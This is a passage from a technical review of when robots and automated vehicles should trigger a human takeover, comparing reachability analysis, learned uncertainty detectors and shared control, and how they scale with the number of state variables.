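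An unasked takeover can be the best choice only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*). The paper's example has *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, which puts this limit at 0.6. For an alert operator with *p* = 0.7, stepping in unasked is best when Δ is between 0.43 and 0.67, and above that the machine should ask. For an inattentive one with *p* = 0.3, stepping in unasked is never best, and the machine should ask once Δ passes 0.5. (The paper's published condition would have the machine ask from 0.29, although by its own table of costs, leaving the machine in control is cheaper up to 0.5.)

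In a simulation of a small drone descending to a target height, this rule had a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated human stayed in control throughout and 45.6 when the machine did. A simple rule that called the human whenever the tracking error was large had the highest total cost, 55.3. The paper attributes this to unnecessary switches, but bad timing seems more likely, because the simple rule switched only 0.92 times per run on average, compared with 1.8 for the optimal one.

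However, the model has no response delay, so the simulated human is fully effective one-tenth of a second after a switch. The whole descent lasts 3 seconds, about as long as an average driver takes to make a first input. The rule can therefore help decide whether to call a person, but the timing of the call must still come from the delayed boundary.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 134 simulated missions in which a robot explored tunnels and a person could help by setting waypoints. While learning when to ask for help, the network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add. It tended to ask when the first was low and the second was high.

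Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot for ten minutes under each of three conditions, while also checking the objects it had detected:

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

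The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. Fewer requests led to more exploration and less effort, which is good evidence that a trigger should depend on whether the person can help. But these robots were mostly stuck or wandering, and a stuck robot can wait for help. Jiang and colleagues timed how long the robot took to recover after an alert. With learned requests the average was 11 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s would travel 220 metres. The researchers did not measure how long before a failure the alert came.

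### Sharing control instead of switching it

A system can also avoid an abrupt handover by combining both sets of commands. If γ is the machine's share of control, the steering command is:

*u* = γ × *u*(machine) + (1 − γ) × *u*(driver)

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, use reachability to set γ. Control shifts in the opposite direction from a takeover request, because the person is driving and the machine helps. The machine's share of control stays low unless the car is close to the boundary of the safe set and the driver's action is much worse than the best one available.

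V was learned from more than 300 recorded avoidance manoeuvres by four drivers. In simulations with a driver who reacted poorly, the system avoided the obstacle in 93.4% of runs, compared with 89.2% for a method based on a map of risk around the obstacle. On a test track, an obstacle appeared 15 metres ahead of a real car travelling at 12.5 m/s, which left 1.2 seconds, too little time for any request to a distracted person to work. The system kept the car clear of the obstacle. In a more urgent test with two drivers, it avoided a collision in both cases, while the other method scraped the obstacle when one of them was driving. The system does not have the guarantee that exact reachability provides, because V is learned and training only penalises the machine for leaving the safe set.

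Unlike switching, blending can steer the car into an obstacle that both the driver and the machine are trying to avoid. If the driver steers left and the machine steers right, equal shares send the car straight ahead. Zhao and colleagues discourage this by penalising disagreement during training, and the machine's share rises when the driver's choice is bad. Cases where the two choices are opposite but both good remain difficult.

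A machine can hand over control to a person gradually. Wang and colleagues simulated this for a platoon of automated cars, which may follow one another only half a second apart. A driver who suddenly takes control finds that gap frightening and brakes hard, which endangers the cars behind. When the driver gained control gradually, over about 10 seconds, the hard braking disappeared.

The platoon damped disturbances only while the driver's share of control was below 32.7%. Above that, each car amplified the speed changes of the one in front, and when the leading vehicle braked hard, collisions became unavoidable once drivers had most of the control. A complete handover ends with the drivers' share at 100%, so the cars need to widen their gaps before then.

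## Which kind of trigger is more conservative?

Researchers have called both kinds of trigger too conservative. In *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) warn that reachability's worst-case assumptions about other cars can badly hinder normal driving. Jeong and colleagues describe an ensemble's calls for help as overly pessimistic. Neither kind is more conservative in general, because a trigger can be conservative in one sense of the word but not in another.

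### Three meanings

"Conservative" can mean that a trigger never misses a failure its model allows, that it raises many false alarms, or that it fires early.

Only reachability analysis can guarantee that a trigger misses no failure its model allows, but this requires an exact value function or a set that is certain to contain every reachable state. The strongest guarantee for a learned score comes from a conformal threshold, which limits the average rate of missed failures in runs like the recorded ones.

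A trigger that fires at V = 0 has the full guarantee and misses nothing under its model, but it fires too late for a person to respond.

A detector that fires early is not necessarily accurate. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared failure detectors on the robot policy π0, which completed 80% of its runs on a set of simulated tasks. In the table, the alarm time is the share of a failed run that had passed at the first alarm, with missed failures counted as 100%. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's published measures.

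| Detector | What it scores | Average alarm time | Failures caught | Good runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | Uncertainty in how the policy generates actions | 16% | 99% | 93% |
| STAC | Inconsistency among sampled actions | 24% | 94% | 79% |
| RND | Novelty of the scene | 41% | 84% | 9% |
| ReAP | Present risk and the predicted result of the next actions | 40% | 78% | 5% |

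Diff-DAgger gave the earliest warnings because it fired in nearly every run, good or bad.

Some researchers use "conservative" in the opposite sense, to mean raising fewer alarms. Römer and colleagues use it this way when they call their rule, which fires only when both novelty and action uncertainty are high, "more conservative" than firing on either score. Their rule still predicted 91% of failures. They suggest firing on either score when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment, though most engineers would say they wanted a conservative trigger in those situations.

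### Where the caution comes from

An engineer can usually trace false alarms from reachability analysis to a particular assumption. The calculation treats other drivers as if they were trying to cause a crash. Over-approximation, for instance through the wrapping effect, adds states that the machine could not reach even under that assumption. Long horizons give every uncertainty more time to grow.

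Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* that forward reachable sets can add further caution. A plan that has to avoid everywhere another car might go doesn't allow for the machine reacting to what that car actually does. Suppose one car follows another at 20 m/s and both can brake at 6 m/s². If the follower plans to hold its speed for 5 seconds, it needs a gap of 67 metres, because it will cover 100 metres while the car ahead could stop within 33. A backward calculation allows for the follower braking as soon as the leader does. Both cars then take the same distance to stop, so any gap is enough.

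Triggers based on learned uncertainty are conservative mainly because of low thresholds and harmless novelty. Almost any score can catch nearly every failure if the threshold is low enough, but the alarms will then be constant. A novelty score also rises in unfamiliar situations that the policy can handle, such as the confetti-covered street. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms, but it also makes the trigger less likely to fire when an unfamiliar scene is dangerous. With reachability analysis, an engineer can instead measure the wind or the brakes and tighten one assumption without changing the others.

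### A controller with both faults

Leung and colleagues tested a reachability controller on a full-size automated car. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited distance, at about 8 m/s. In most trials, the other car was virtual, and a person steered it with a joystick, sometimes straight into the automated car's path.

In these tests, the usual rule of switching to the strongest avoiding action near V = 0 produced heavy braking and sharp swerves well outside the lane. Leung and colleagues proposed a gentler rule. Once V falls to 5 centimetres, the controller may choose only actions that stop V from falling further, whatever the other driver does. Among those, it picks the one that best follows the planned path. With this rule, the car swerved or braked less and was almost as safe.

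V dropped below zero under both rules, although in theory it should have stayed above. In one case it fell from about 0.5 metres to −0.3 metres within a few tenths of a second. A value of −0.3 means the cars would overlap by 30 centimetres if the other driver acted as dangerously as possible and the automated car made the best possible response. V fell below zero mainly because the model of the automated car allowed its steering angle to change instantly, when turning the steering from one limit to the other actually takes about 2 seconds.

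The same calculation was too cautious about the other car. It assumed that the human driver could also change direction instantly, so the automated car sometimes swerved when the other car was only slightly off-centre in its own lane. A buffer large enough to give the steering time to work would have had to exceed 0.5 metres. But V was already about 0.5 when the cars were side by side, so with that buffer the safety rule would have prevented the lane swap even with a careful human driver.

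A reachability trigger can therefore both raise false alarms and miss failures, depending on which part of the model is wrong. Assuming that both cars had the same limits on power, steering and grip also made the trigger less conservative. If the other car were faster or more agile, the set of unsafe states might keep growing as the calculation extended further into the future.

### Assuming less about other drivers

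The most direct way to reduce false alarms in traffic is to assume that other drivers will use only part of what their cars can do. Li and colleagues divided recorded driving into six modes: slowing down, holding speed, speeding up, turning left, turning right and going round a roundabout. They computed a separate value function for each mode from the range of accelerations and turn rates in the data. The automated car predicts the other car's path, identifies its mode and uses the matching value function. If the behaviour fits none of the six, it assumes that the other car could use its full physical range.

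They tested this in simulation at a junction and a roundabout. Without a safety controller, the two cars were within a metre of each other in 55 instances. The narrower assumptions reduced this to 4, and the full worst case to 2. In five of the six test situations, the car with narrower assumptions also kept closer to its planned path. In the sixth, it dodged an oncoming car and ended up near the kerb, and a second controller then steered it away from the kerb and further from its route.

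The drawback is that safety is guaranteed only with some probability. Li and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the probability that the predicted path is right by the probability that they have identified the right mode. If these are 90% and 80%, the guarantee holds with a probability of only 72%, even with a perfect model of both cars. The simulations did not test this weaker guarantee, because the other car always followed its predicted path exactly.

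The planner in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) learns the limits during the drive. It starts by assuming that other drivers speed up or slow down by no more than 0.2 m/s², and widens this range whenever a driver exceeds it. Over the planner's 4-second horizon, a car's possible positions span 3.2 metres along the road under the initial range, compared with 48 metres under a worst case of 3 m/s². The planner also keeps an escape route ready that avoids all the positions allowed by the current limits.

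They simulated a motorway driver who begins a lane change, pauses, and then cuts in abruptly. Each version of the planner faced this 33 times with slightly different starting gaps:

| Assumption about other drivers | Runs with a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| They keep moving as they are now | 27% | 19.9 m/s |
| They stay within limits learned during the drive | 0% | 19.3 m/s |
| They may accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 15.8 m/s |

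With the learned limits, the car had no collisions and lost little speed, but it came within 1.5 metres of another vehicle, compared with 6.5 metres under the worst-case assumption. No collisions in 33 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9%.

The guarantee holds only while other drivers stay within the learned limits, and for normal driving the proof requires them to do so for the whole 4-second horizon. It therefore lapses when a driver does something new, which is when it matters most. For example, the limits are narrowest for a driver who has cruised steadily for ten minutes, but that driver can still swerve. The planner then widens the limits and replans, which worked in these tests, but no proof covers the swerve itself.

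### Reachability against an ensemble

Jeong and colleagues compared the two kinds of trigger directly. They tested a learned, policy-conditioned reachability value against an ensemble of five policies on two simulated tasks. The first task, with four state variables, was the drive through a narrow passage described earlier. In the second, with 20 state variables, a robot arm had to lift a mug or a bowl. They also tested a third trigger that used an ordinary learned value, which adds up expected rewards over time instead of recording how close the robot comes to failure.

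The published table gives every result as a share of all trials, which hides how many failures each trigger caught. Converted into shares of failed and successful runs, the results are:

| Task and trigger | Runs that failed | Failures caught | Good runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, ensemble | 22% | 9% | 16% |
| Vehicle, sum of rewards | 42% | 14% | 8% |
| Vehicle, reachability value | 42% | 90% | 2% |
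| Arm, ensemble | 33% | 84% | 49% |
| Arm, sum of rewards | 27% | 18% | 12% |
| Arm, reachability value | 26% | 52% | 18% |

For the vehicle, the reachability value was far better on both counts. Jeong and colleagues call the ensemble pessimistic here because of its false alarms, but it also missed 91% of failures. It was more likely to fire in a good run than in a bad one, so it was simply a poor detector. (The paper gives it an F1 score of 0.80 all the same, because that score treats successful runs as the cases to detect.)

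The threshold may explain part of this. The vehicle's turn rate could range from −2 to 2, and the ensemble called for a human when the variance of its five proposals passed 2.5. If four copies turn fully right and the fifth fully left, the variance is only 2.56, so the copies had to disagree strongly to trigger a call. Jeong and colleagues tuned this threshold by hand to keep both kinds of error low, which suggests that a lower one would have caused many more false alarms. A deeper reason is probably that the copies all learned from the same demonstrations, so they could agree on a route that ended in a wall.

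The result is less clear for the robot arm, where the ensemble was the more cautious trigger, catching more failures and raising more false alarms. But the gap between failures caught and false alarms was 35 percentage points for the ensemble and 34 for the reachability value. Each trigger was tested at only one threshold, so the results can't show whether the reachability value was a better detector or just fired less often.

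The choice between them would depend on how common and how serious failures are. Switching from the reachability value to the ensemble adds about two false alarms for each extra failure caught if 30% of runs fail, and about 960 if 1 run in 1,000 fails. The total number of correct decisions doesn't help with the choice either. The reachability value was right in 74.4% of the arm's trials, but a trigger that never fired would have been right just as often, because 74.4% of the trials succeeded.

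Good detection scores do not show that a trigger is worth having. In the robot-arm simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, detectors passed the usual tests of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 verdicts. Yet none of 15 comparisons showed that stopping and resetting the robot at an alarm had a lower cost than never intervening. One detector, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, added the equivalent of 0.08 resets per completed task.

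In the comparison by Jeong and colleagues, 22% of vehicle runs failed in the ensemble's trials and 42% failed in the others, too large a difference to be chance over 10,000 trials. The triggers therefore did not face the same mix of easy and hard cases, which further weakens the comparison.

The reachability value is not proven correct either, because it comes from a neural network. Jeong and colleagues checked the network's predictions against what the policy did. For the vehicle, they tested a grid of a million states and found the network right in 95% of them. It classified 3% of failures as successes and 6% of successes as failures. In the trigger test above, it missed 10% of failures and raised false alarms in 2% of good runs, so the more common error differed between the two tests.

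The arm tests used starting states near the boundary between predicted success and failure, where mistakes are most likely. The network classified 75% of these states correctly but labeled 46% of the failures as successes. In theory, the discounting used in training makes the value conservative, but the network's errors can go in either direction, and here they evidently outweighed that effect.

### People step in earlier still

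A person watching a less conservative machine can interrupt it more often. McPherson and colleagues tested this with 12 people and simulated robot vehicles. Participants drove a robot for a minute to learn how it handled, then watched robots heading for obstacles and chose when to step in.

People intervened 440 times in that stage, and 397 of those interventions (90%) came while the robot was still inside its computed safe set.

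In the main task, robots crossed a screen with ten obstacles and had a 20% chance of failing to detect each obstacle they approached. The supervisor had to spot these failures from the robots' movements and remove the obstacle before a robot hit it. The supervisor lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash, and a new obstacle appeared elsewhere after each removal, so clearing the whole screen was not a good strategy. A removal counted as a false alarm if every nearby robot had already detected the obstacle and would have avoided it.

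| Safe set that the robots used | Average false alarms per trial |
|---|---|
| Standard, from the robots' true dynamics | 12.54 |
| Fitted to the supervisor's own interventions | 7.31 |
| Standard, with every obstacle doubled in size | 4.68 |

Both alternatives caused significantly fewer false alarms than the standard set, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Until it turns, a robot that waits for the last safe moment looks just like one that has not detected the obstacle. If it turns earlier, the supervisor can tell that it has detected the obstacle.

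McPherson and colleagues expected people to prefer the fitted set to the doubled obstacles because it led to shorter detours for 9 of 11 participants. But preference scores were indistinguishable from neutral (p = 0.8), and trust did not improve significantly over the standard set. The researchers suspect that participants cared more about being able to tell what the robots would do than about short routes. If longer routes are acceptable, simply exaggerating the obstacles may therefore work about as well as fitting a safe set to each supervisor.

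### What extra caution cannot fix

A reachability trigger cannot react to an obstacle that is missing from its model. When one of McPherson and colleagues' robots failed to detect an obstacle, it computed its safe set without that obstacle. Doubling the size of every known obstacle does not help a robot avoid one it has not detected, so only the person could prevent the crash.

The fallback action has the same weakness. In one of Leung and colleagues' simulations, the calculation included the other car but not the wall at the edge of the road, so the automated car avoided the other car by swerving completely off the road. When they added the wall through a second value function, the car reacted to it only at the last moment and braked almost to a stop. When the planner instead accounted for the wall over its whole horizon of about two seconds, the car steered back smoothly.

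The corresponding blind spot of learned uncertainty is a confident mistake. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) describes a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Its actions are consistent from one moment to the next, so a score based on inconsistency stays low. The ensemble in the MetaDrive simulations similarly failed to trigger a request for help when the car in front turned. If a confident mistake scores no higher than a normal run, a threshold low enough to catch it will also trigger takeovers in normal runs.

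The paper's own monitor, Sentinel, adds a separate check for such cases. One part detects erratic changes in the robot's planned actions, and in the other, a vision-language model judges whether the robot is making progress on its task. The progress check has to observe the robot for longer, so it is better suited to failures that don't need an immediate response, such as a misplaced object, than to an imminent collision. A later account of the same system, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), acknowledges that the two checks may not cover every kind of failure. Sentinel also detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them, and has no formal guarantee of catching them.

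## How does each method scale with the number of state variables?

The car in the earlier examples has two state variables, but a typical model of a quadrotor drone has 13. A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation on a grid becomes impractical beyond about six. Set propagation can handle far more if the dynamics are linear, and the computation needed for a learned uncertainty score hardly depends on the number of state variables. Researchers have used neural networks to extend Hamilton-Jacobi reachability well past six variables, but this sacrifices the proof that made the method attractive, and they have recovered only parts of it.

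### The grid

The standard method stores V at every point of a grid and applies the recursion to all the points until the values settle. With 100 points per variable, the sizes are:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory at 4 bytes per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 400 million terabytes |

This exponential growth is called the **curse of dimensionality**. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, put the practical limit at five or six variables. Better hardware barely raises this limit, since a computer with 100 times the memory can handle only one more variable. A coarser grid doesn't help much either. With 20 points per variable, ten variables still need about 41 terabytes, and points covering a distance of 100 metres are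 more than 5 metres apart.

### Splitting a system into parts

A better choice of variables can sometimes reduce the number needed. Two vehicles moving in a plane have six state variables, two position coordinates and a heading for each, but whether they collide depends only on their relative position and heading, which take three. Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, use this reduction to check a six-variable neural network against a three-variable grid solution.

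Decomposition goes further and solves several small problems separately. Suppose a robot has to stay inside a rectangular room and has one motor for each direction. Its four variables are a position and a speed in each direction, so a full grid needs 10⁸ points. But each direction can be solved as its own two-variable problem, so two grids of 10⁴ points are enough. The robot's V is the smaller of the two values.

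This answer is exact because each part's future depends only on its own variables and its own motor. A round pillar in the room would rule out the split, because hitting it depends on both positions. Shared controls are more dangerous because they can make the combined V too high, and the trigger can then miss a failure. For example, if the battery cannot power full braking in both directions together, each part may look safe by itself even though the robot can keep only one of them safe.

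### A network in place of the grid

In 2021, Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced DeepReach, which replaces the grid with a neural network. The network takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. A later version builds in the known value at the final time *T*:

V(*s*, *t*) = *l*(*s*) + (*T* − *t*) × *N*(*s*, *t*)

Here *N* is the network's output. At time *T* the second term vanishes, leaving the present margin *l*(*s*), as the Hamilton-Jacobi equation requires.

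In training, the program picks random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation, and adjusts the weights to reduce this error, called the residual. It needs no examples with correct answers. The network's size hardly depends on the number of state variables. In the tests by Feng, Qiu and Bansal, each layer had 512 neurons, so one more variable adds 512 weights.

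According to Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026), in *HJ-Gauss*, DeepReach's reported results reach nine or ten variables, and its accuracy falls as the number grows. (The learned reachability value in Jeong and colleagues' tests was also less accurate with 20 variables than with 4, although the second test used harder states.)

DeepReach can also fail on small problems. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling, described by its height, its speed and a fixed thrust setting. Of the states DeepReach classified as safe, 81% ended in a crash. The network had labelled nearly every state safe, so a trigger that relied on it would almost never fire. On a racing car with seven variables, Feng, Qiu and Bansal found that the network's output stayed at *l*, the distance to the edge of the track, so a trigger based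 on that output would ignore the car's speed.

### Better guidance in training

Feng, Qiu and Bansal traced these failures to the residual, which is a weak training signal, and added approximate values of V from model predictive control. From a random starting state, their program simulates 100 slightly different sequences of actions, keeps the one with the largest minimum margin, and repeats this ten times with variations on the best sequence so far. The result can fall short of the true V, because a better sequence may exist, but it gives the network a specific value to match. Training begins near the final time and gradually extends backwards, as the recursion does.

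Their measure of success was how much of the state space they could still classify as safe after a statistical check on the network's errors:

| System | Variables | DeepReach | With simulated examples | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus the thrust setting | 0% | 24.6% | 0.1 hours |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% | 5.0 hours |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% | 3.0 hours |
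| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% | 2.8 hours |

(The last row gives the share of the correct set that the network recovered. For the vertical drone, a grid calculation puts the true safe set at 26.2%.)

Feng, Qiu and Bansal conclude that the computation required depends more on the problem's complexity than on its number of variables. The racing car took the longest to train, which is consistent with this, but the 40-variable system is easier than its size suggests. One "publisher" variable affects each of 39 "subscribers", which affect neither the publisher nor one another. The system can therefore be decomposed into 39 two-variable problems and solved exactly, which let the researchers check their answer. The quadrotor is a better guide to what the method can do for a single machine, but no exact answer exists for it.

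The racing car tests show that an imperfect value function can still make a useful safety system. A driving policy trained by imitation crashed in all 30 simulated runs, after 36 metres on average. With the learned V used to correct the policy's actions, the car never crashed and averaged 187 metres in the 25 seconds allowed. Computing a safe action took about 2 milliseconds. The tests included no disturbances, so the results don't cover wind or other drivers.

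Other researchers have changed what the training penalises or where it concentrates. DeepReach penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, although an overestimate can cause a missed failure and an underestimate only a false alarm. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) biases the estimate downwards using a chosen parameter ε. It proves that the exact solution of its modified equation never exceeds V and is at most ε × τ below it, where τ is the time remaining. With ε at 0.2 metres per second and 5 seconds remaining, the boundary of the safe set would move by at most 1 metre of margin. On four systems with 3, 6, 9 and 13 variables, all with worst-case disturbances, the trained networks misclassified fewer unsafe states than DeepReach and an improved version of it. They also led to fewer collisions, with only slightly more interventions.

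*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the training on states near the boundary, which random sampling rarely hits. They find the paths that just touch the edge of the track without leaving it, then trace them backwards in time. Their racing car model has eight variables, and the resulting safety system corrects a human driver's steering and torque in about 3 milliseconds.

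*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate value functions for the largest number of variables, up to 80, again on a publisher-subscriber system. For many machines, the best emergency action sets every control to one of its limits, such as full braking. Ten controls have 1,024 combinations of limits, but the program tests each control separately, which takes only 20 evaluations of the network.

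They also trained a safety system for a small racing car that takes more than 16,000 numbers describing the view from the car, and it worked on a physical car and on unfamiliar tracks. Those numbers are observations, though, and the car's motion still depends on only a handful of state variables. (World models that learn the dynamics from camera images are a separate approach, in which the model itself may be wrong.)

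### Forty variables and more, with weaker checks

Lee and colleagues wanted a recursion with only one solution, but without discounting, which changes V. They work backwards through time in slices and, at each slice, solve:

V(*s*, *t*) = min{ *l*(*s*), (1 − β) × V(*s*, *t* + Δ*t*) + β × max over *a* of V(*s*′, *t*) }

The first V on the right comes from the later slice, which the program has already solved. The factor β lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the sizes of two time steps, one between slices and one for moving from *s* to *s*′. Each round multiplies the error by at most β, so with β = 0.5, ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. This makes the calculation a contraction, which means it always converges to a single answer. Lee and colleagues prove that this answer approaches the true V as both time steps shrink.

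Lee and colleagues' tests also show that the usual scores can be misleading. On a million random states of the 40-variable system, the network trained with model predictive control did better than the new method. Of the states it classified as safe, 0.25% were unsafe, compared with 3.04% for the new method. But when Lee and colleagues compared the boundary of the set with the exact one on 100 two-dimensional slices, the network trained with model predictive control produced the wrong number of boundary curves on 72% of them, compared with 27% for the new method. On 9% of the slices, it produced no boundary.

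Random states miss errors in the middle of a high-dimensional space because they hardly ever fall there. The chance that all 40 variables lie in the middle half of their ranges is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, so a million random states will almost certainly include none. Yet many machines spend most of their time in such a region. A drone, for example, usually flies nearly level, with little rotation. A trigger can therefore score very well on random states and still fire at the wrong moment in normal use.

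Li, Verma and colleagues address machines for which no formula gives the best action, so that the program has to search for it at every training step. Normally the training would also have to track how the result of that search changes with the network's weights. They prove that under mild conditions this effect is zero, which saves much of the computation. They tested the method on groups of pursuers and evaders, with two variables per pair, and compared the network's predictions with 2,048 simulated chases:

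| | 10 variables (5 pairs) | 50 variables (25 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted escapes that ended in escape | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| Predicted captures that ended in capture | 94.7% | 85.4% |

For a trigger, the first row concerns missed failures and the second concerns false alarms. Both get worse as the number of state variables grows. The learned network also chose the pursuers' moves, so a better pursuer might have caught some of the evaders that escaped. Because the pairs do not interact, 25 two-variable grids would have provided a stronger check by giving the exact answer for all 50 variables.

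Molu and colleagues use neither a grid nor a network. To estimate V at a state, their program draws thousands of random points *y* around it and computes:

V(*s*) ≈ −(1/*c*) × log( average of exp(−*c* × *l*(*y*)) )

When *c* is positive, the points with the smallest margins count most. The program then recalculates *c* from the dynamics and repeats the process. Memory use grows only linearly with the number of variables. A chase with 15 rockets and 45 variables needed 7.2 megabytes and about 13 seconds.

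The formula is exact only for one special form of the equation, and for the rest an error remains however many points the program draws. With three variables, the answers differed from a grid's by 2 to 13%, and one calculation took 129 seconds where the grid took 1.3. With 45 variables there was nothing to compare against. Successive rounds changed the answer by less than 0.1% on average, which shows that the calculation settled, though possibly on a wrong value. Molu and colleagues say themselves that this result demonstrates "scalability, not certified accuracy". (They also analyse a flock of 100,000 starlings, but as many small problems.)

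### Recovering part of the proof

The strongest remedy is to prove a limit on the network's error. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) use a solver, a program that searches for any state and time at which the residual exceeds a chosen bound. If the solver finds one, they train the network further around that point. If it proves that none exists, the network's value is within a known distance ε of the true V everywhere in the region. A trigger that fires whenever the network's value is ε or less would then have the full guarantee.

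The proof is slow even for a small problem. The demonstration has two state variables, position and speed, like the car, and a network of 16 neurons. Proving an error bound of 0.30 took 23 minutes, and tightening it to 0.243 took another 92 minutes for the final proof alone. Attempts to tighten it further failed, although 0.243 is still large relative to the value being approximated, which starts at only −0.5 in the centre of the set. Larger networks make the search harder, so this kind of proof is far from feasible for the quadrotor's network, which has layers of 512 neurons.

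Givens and colleagues prove a similar result that needs only an upper limit on the residual. If the residual never exceeds δ, raising the trigger's threshold from zero to δ × *T* covers every unsafe state. But they estimate δ from a finite number of samples, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

Statistical verification needs the same number of simulations for 2 state variables as for 40. In the simplest version, an engineer draws random states from the set that the network classifies as safe and runs a simulation from each one. If more than 0.1% of the set were unsafe, the chance that 36,900 random states would all turn out safe is less than 10⁻¹⁶. Feng, Qiu and Bansal use a more flexible version, also with 0.1% and 10⁻¹⁶, that raises the threshold for classifying a state as safe until the remaining set passes.

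The guarantee applies to states drawn at random, and the machine may spend its time in the unsafe 0.1%. It also doesn't limit failures per trip, since one trip goes through thousands of states. Disturbances weaken it further because each simulation tests only one, and a state that is safe in one gust may not be safe in the worst. If the network is poor, little or none of its safe set passes the test. No part of DeepReach's safe set passed for the racing car, so a trigger with that guarantee would fire in every state.

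In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of the lost states. They first compute a cautious safe set with a statistical guarantee for the whole state space. While the machine is running, a second calculation checks the region around its current state and adds back parts of that region that the first one excluded. In simulated drone races, this let the drone reach its goal safely more often.

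### Set propagation

A forward calculation follows one policy from one small set of states, so it avoids the grid altogether. For a linear system with *n* variables, moving a zonotope one step ahead means multiplying an *n* × *n* matrix by each of its *p* generators, which takes *n*² × *p* multiplications. If the program keeps ten generators per variable, that is 10*n*³:

| State variables | Multiplications per step |
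|---|---|
| 6 | 2,160 |
| 100 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 10 billion |

An ordinary processor can do the last of these in about a second. Much larger systems can be analysed if they have special structure. In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (2019), Bak, Tran and Johnson analysed a linear system with a billion variables. That was possible because each variable depended directly on only a few others, and both the initial uncertainty and the failure condition involved only a few combinations of variables.

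Nonlinear systems are much harder, because the program may have to split the set to keep its errors small. Splitting brings back the curse of dimensionality, since halving the range of every variable produces 1,024 pieces with ten variables and over a million with twenty. If the policy is a neural network, the program must also bound the network's output over each piece. In the ARCH competition, a yearly comparison of verification tools, most test problems with neural controllers have between 2 and 12 variables. A small system can still be difficult if its starting set is large or its time horizon is long.

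### Learned uncertainty

An ensemble of five policies takes five network passes per decision, whether the input is two numbers or a camera image. Training all five copies multiplies the compute needed for training, but this happens in advance. A detector that uses the policy's internal vectors, like the one by Gu and colleagues, takes even less compute.

A conformal guarantee does not weaken as the number of state variables grows, because it applies to a single score per run.

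With more state variables, the uncertainty score can become worse at separating failures from successes, partly because distances become more alike. The distance between two random points in a square typically varies by about half its average, but in a 100-dimensional cube it varies by only about 6%. The nearest recording is then hardly nearer than the others, so distance is a poor measure of whether a situation is familiar. Networks' internal vectors are less affected because they tend to vary in far fewer directions than they have components.

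The data needed to cover every combination of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of ten variables into ten ranges and recording every combination once would take 10 billion recordings. Real machines visit only a small part of that space, so the number of variables is a poor guide to how well a learned uncertainty score will work. In the comparison by Jeong and colleagues, the ensemble separated failures from successes better on the 20-variable arm than on the 4-variable vehicle.

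| Method | Cost as variables are added | Largest demonstrated size | Guarantee that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 times more per variable | 5 to 6 variables | Full, apart from grid error |
| Decomposition | Adds up over the parts | 40 variables, in parts of 2 | Full, if the parts are self-contained and their controls do not conflict |
| Network trained on the equation | Hours of training, depending mostly on the dynamics | 13 for a single machine, 80 for a system of small parts | None without further checks |
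| Monte Carlo solver | Memory grows in proportion | 45, with no reference answer | Only if the remaining error has a known limit |
| Network with a proven error bound | Hours even for a tiny network | 2 | Full, after allowing for the bound |
| Network with sampled verification | Same number of simulations | 40 | A limit on the unsafe share of random states |
| Set propagation, linear | About *n*³ per step | A billion, with special structure | Full |
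| Set propagation, neural controller | Up to 2ⁿ pieces if the program splits every range | About 12 in standard tests | Full, but often with many false alarms |
| Learned uncertainty | A few network passes | Camera images | An average error rate for similar runs |

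## Can reachability and learned uncertainty be combined in one trigger?

Reachability and learned uncertainty can be combined in one trigger. Since 2025, robotics researchers have run the reachability calculation inside a model learned from camera images, and counted situations the model cannot predict as failures. A single value, V, then covers both known and unknown dangers. A negative V does not show which kind is ahead, and this matters much more to a person taking over than to an automatic fallback.

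### Reachability in a learned model

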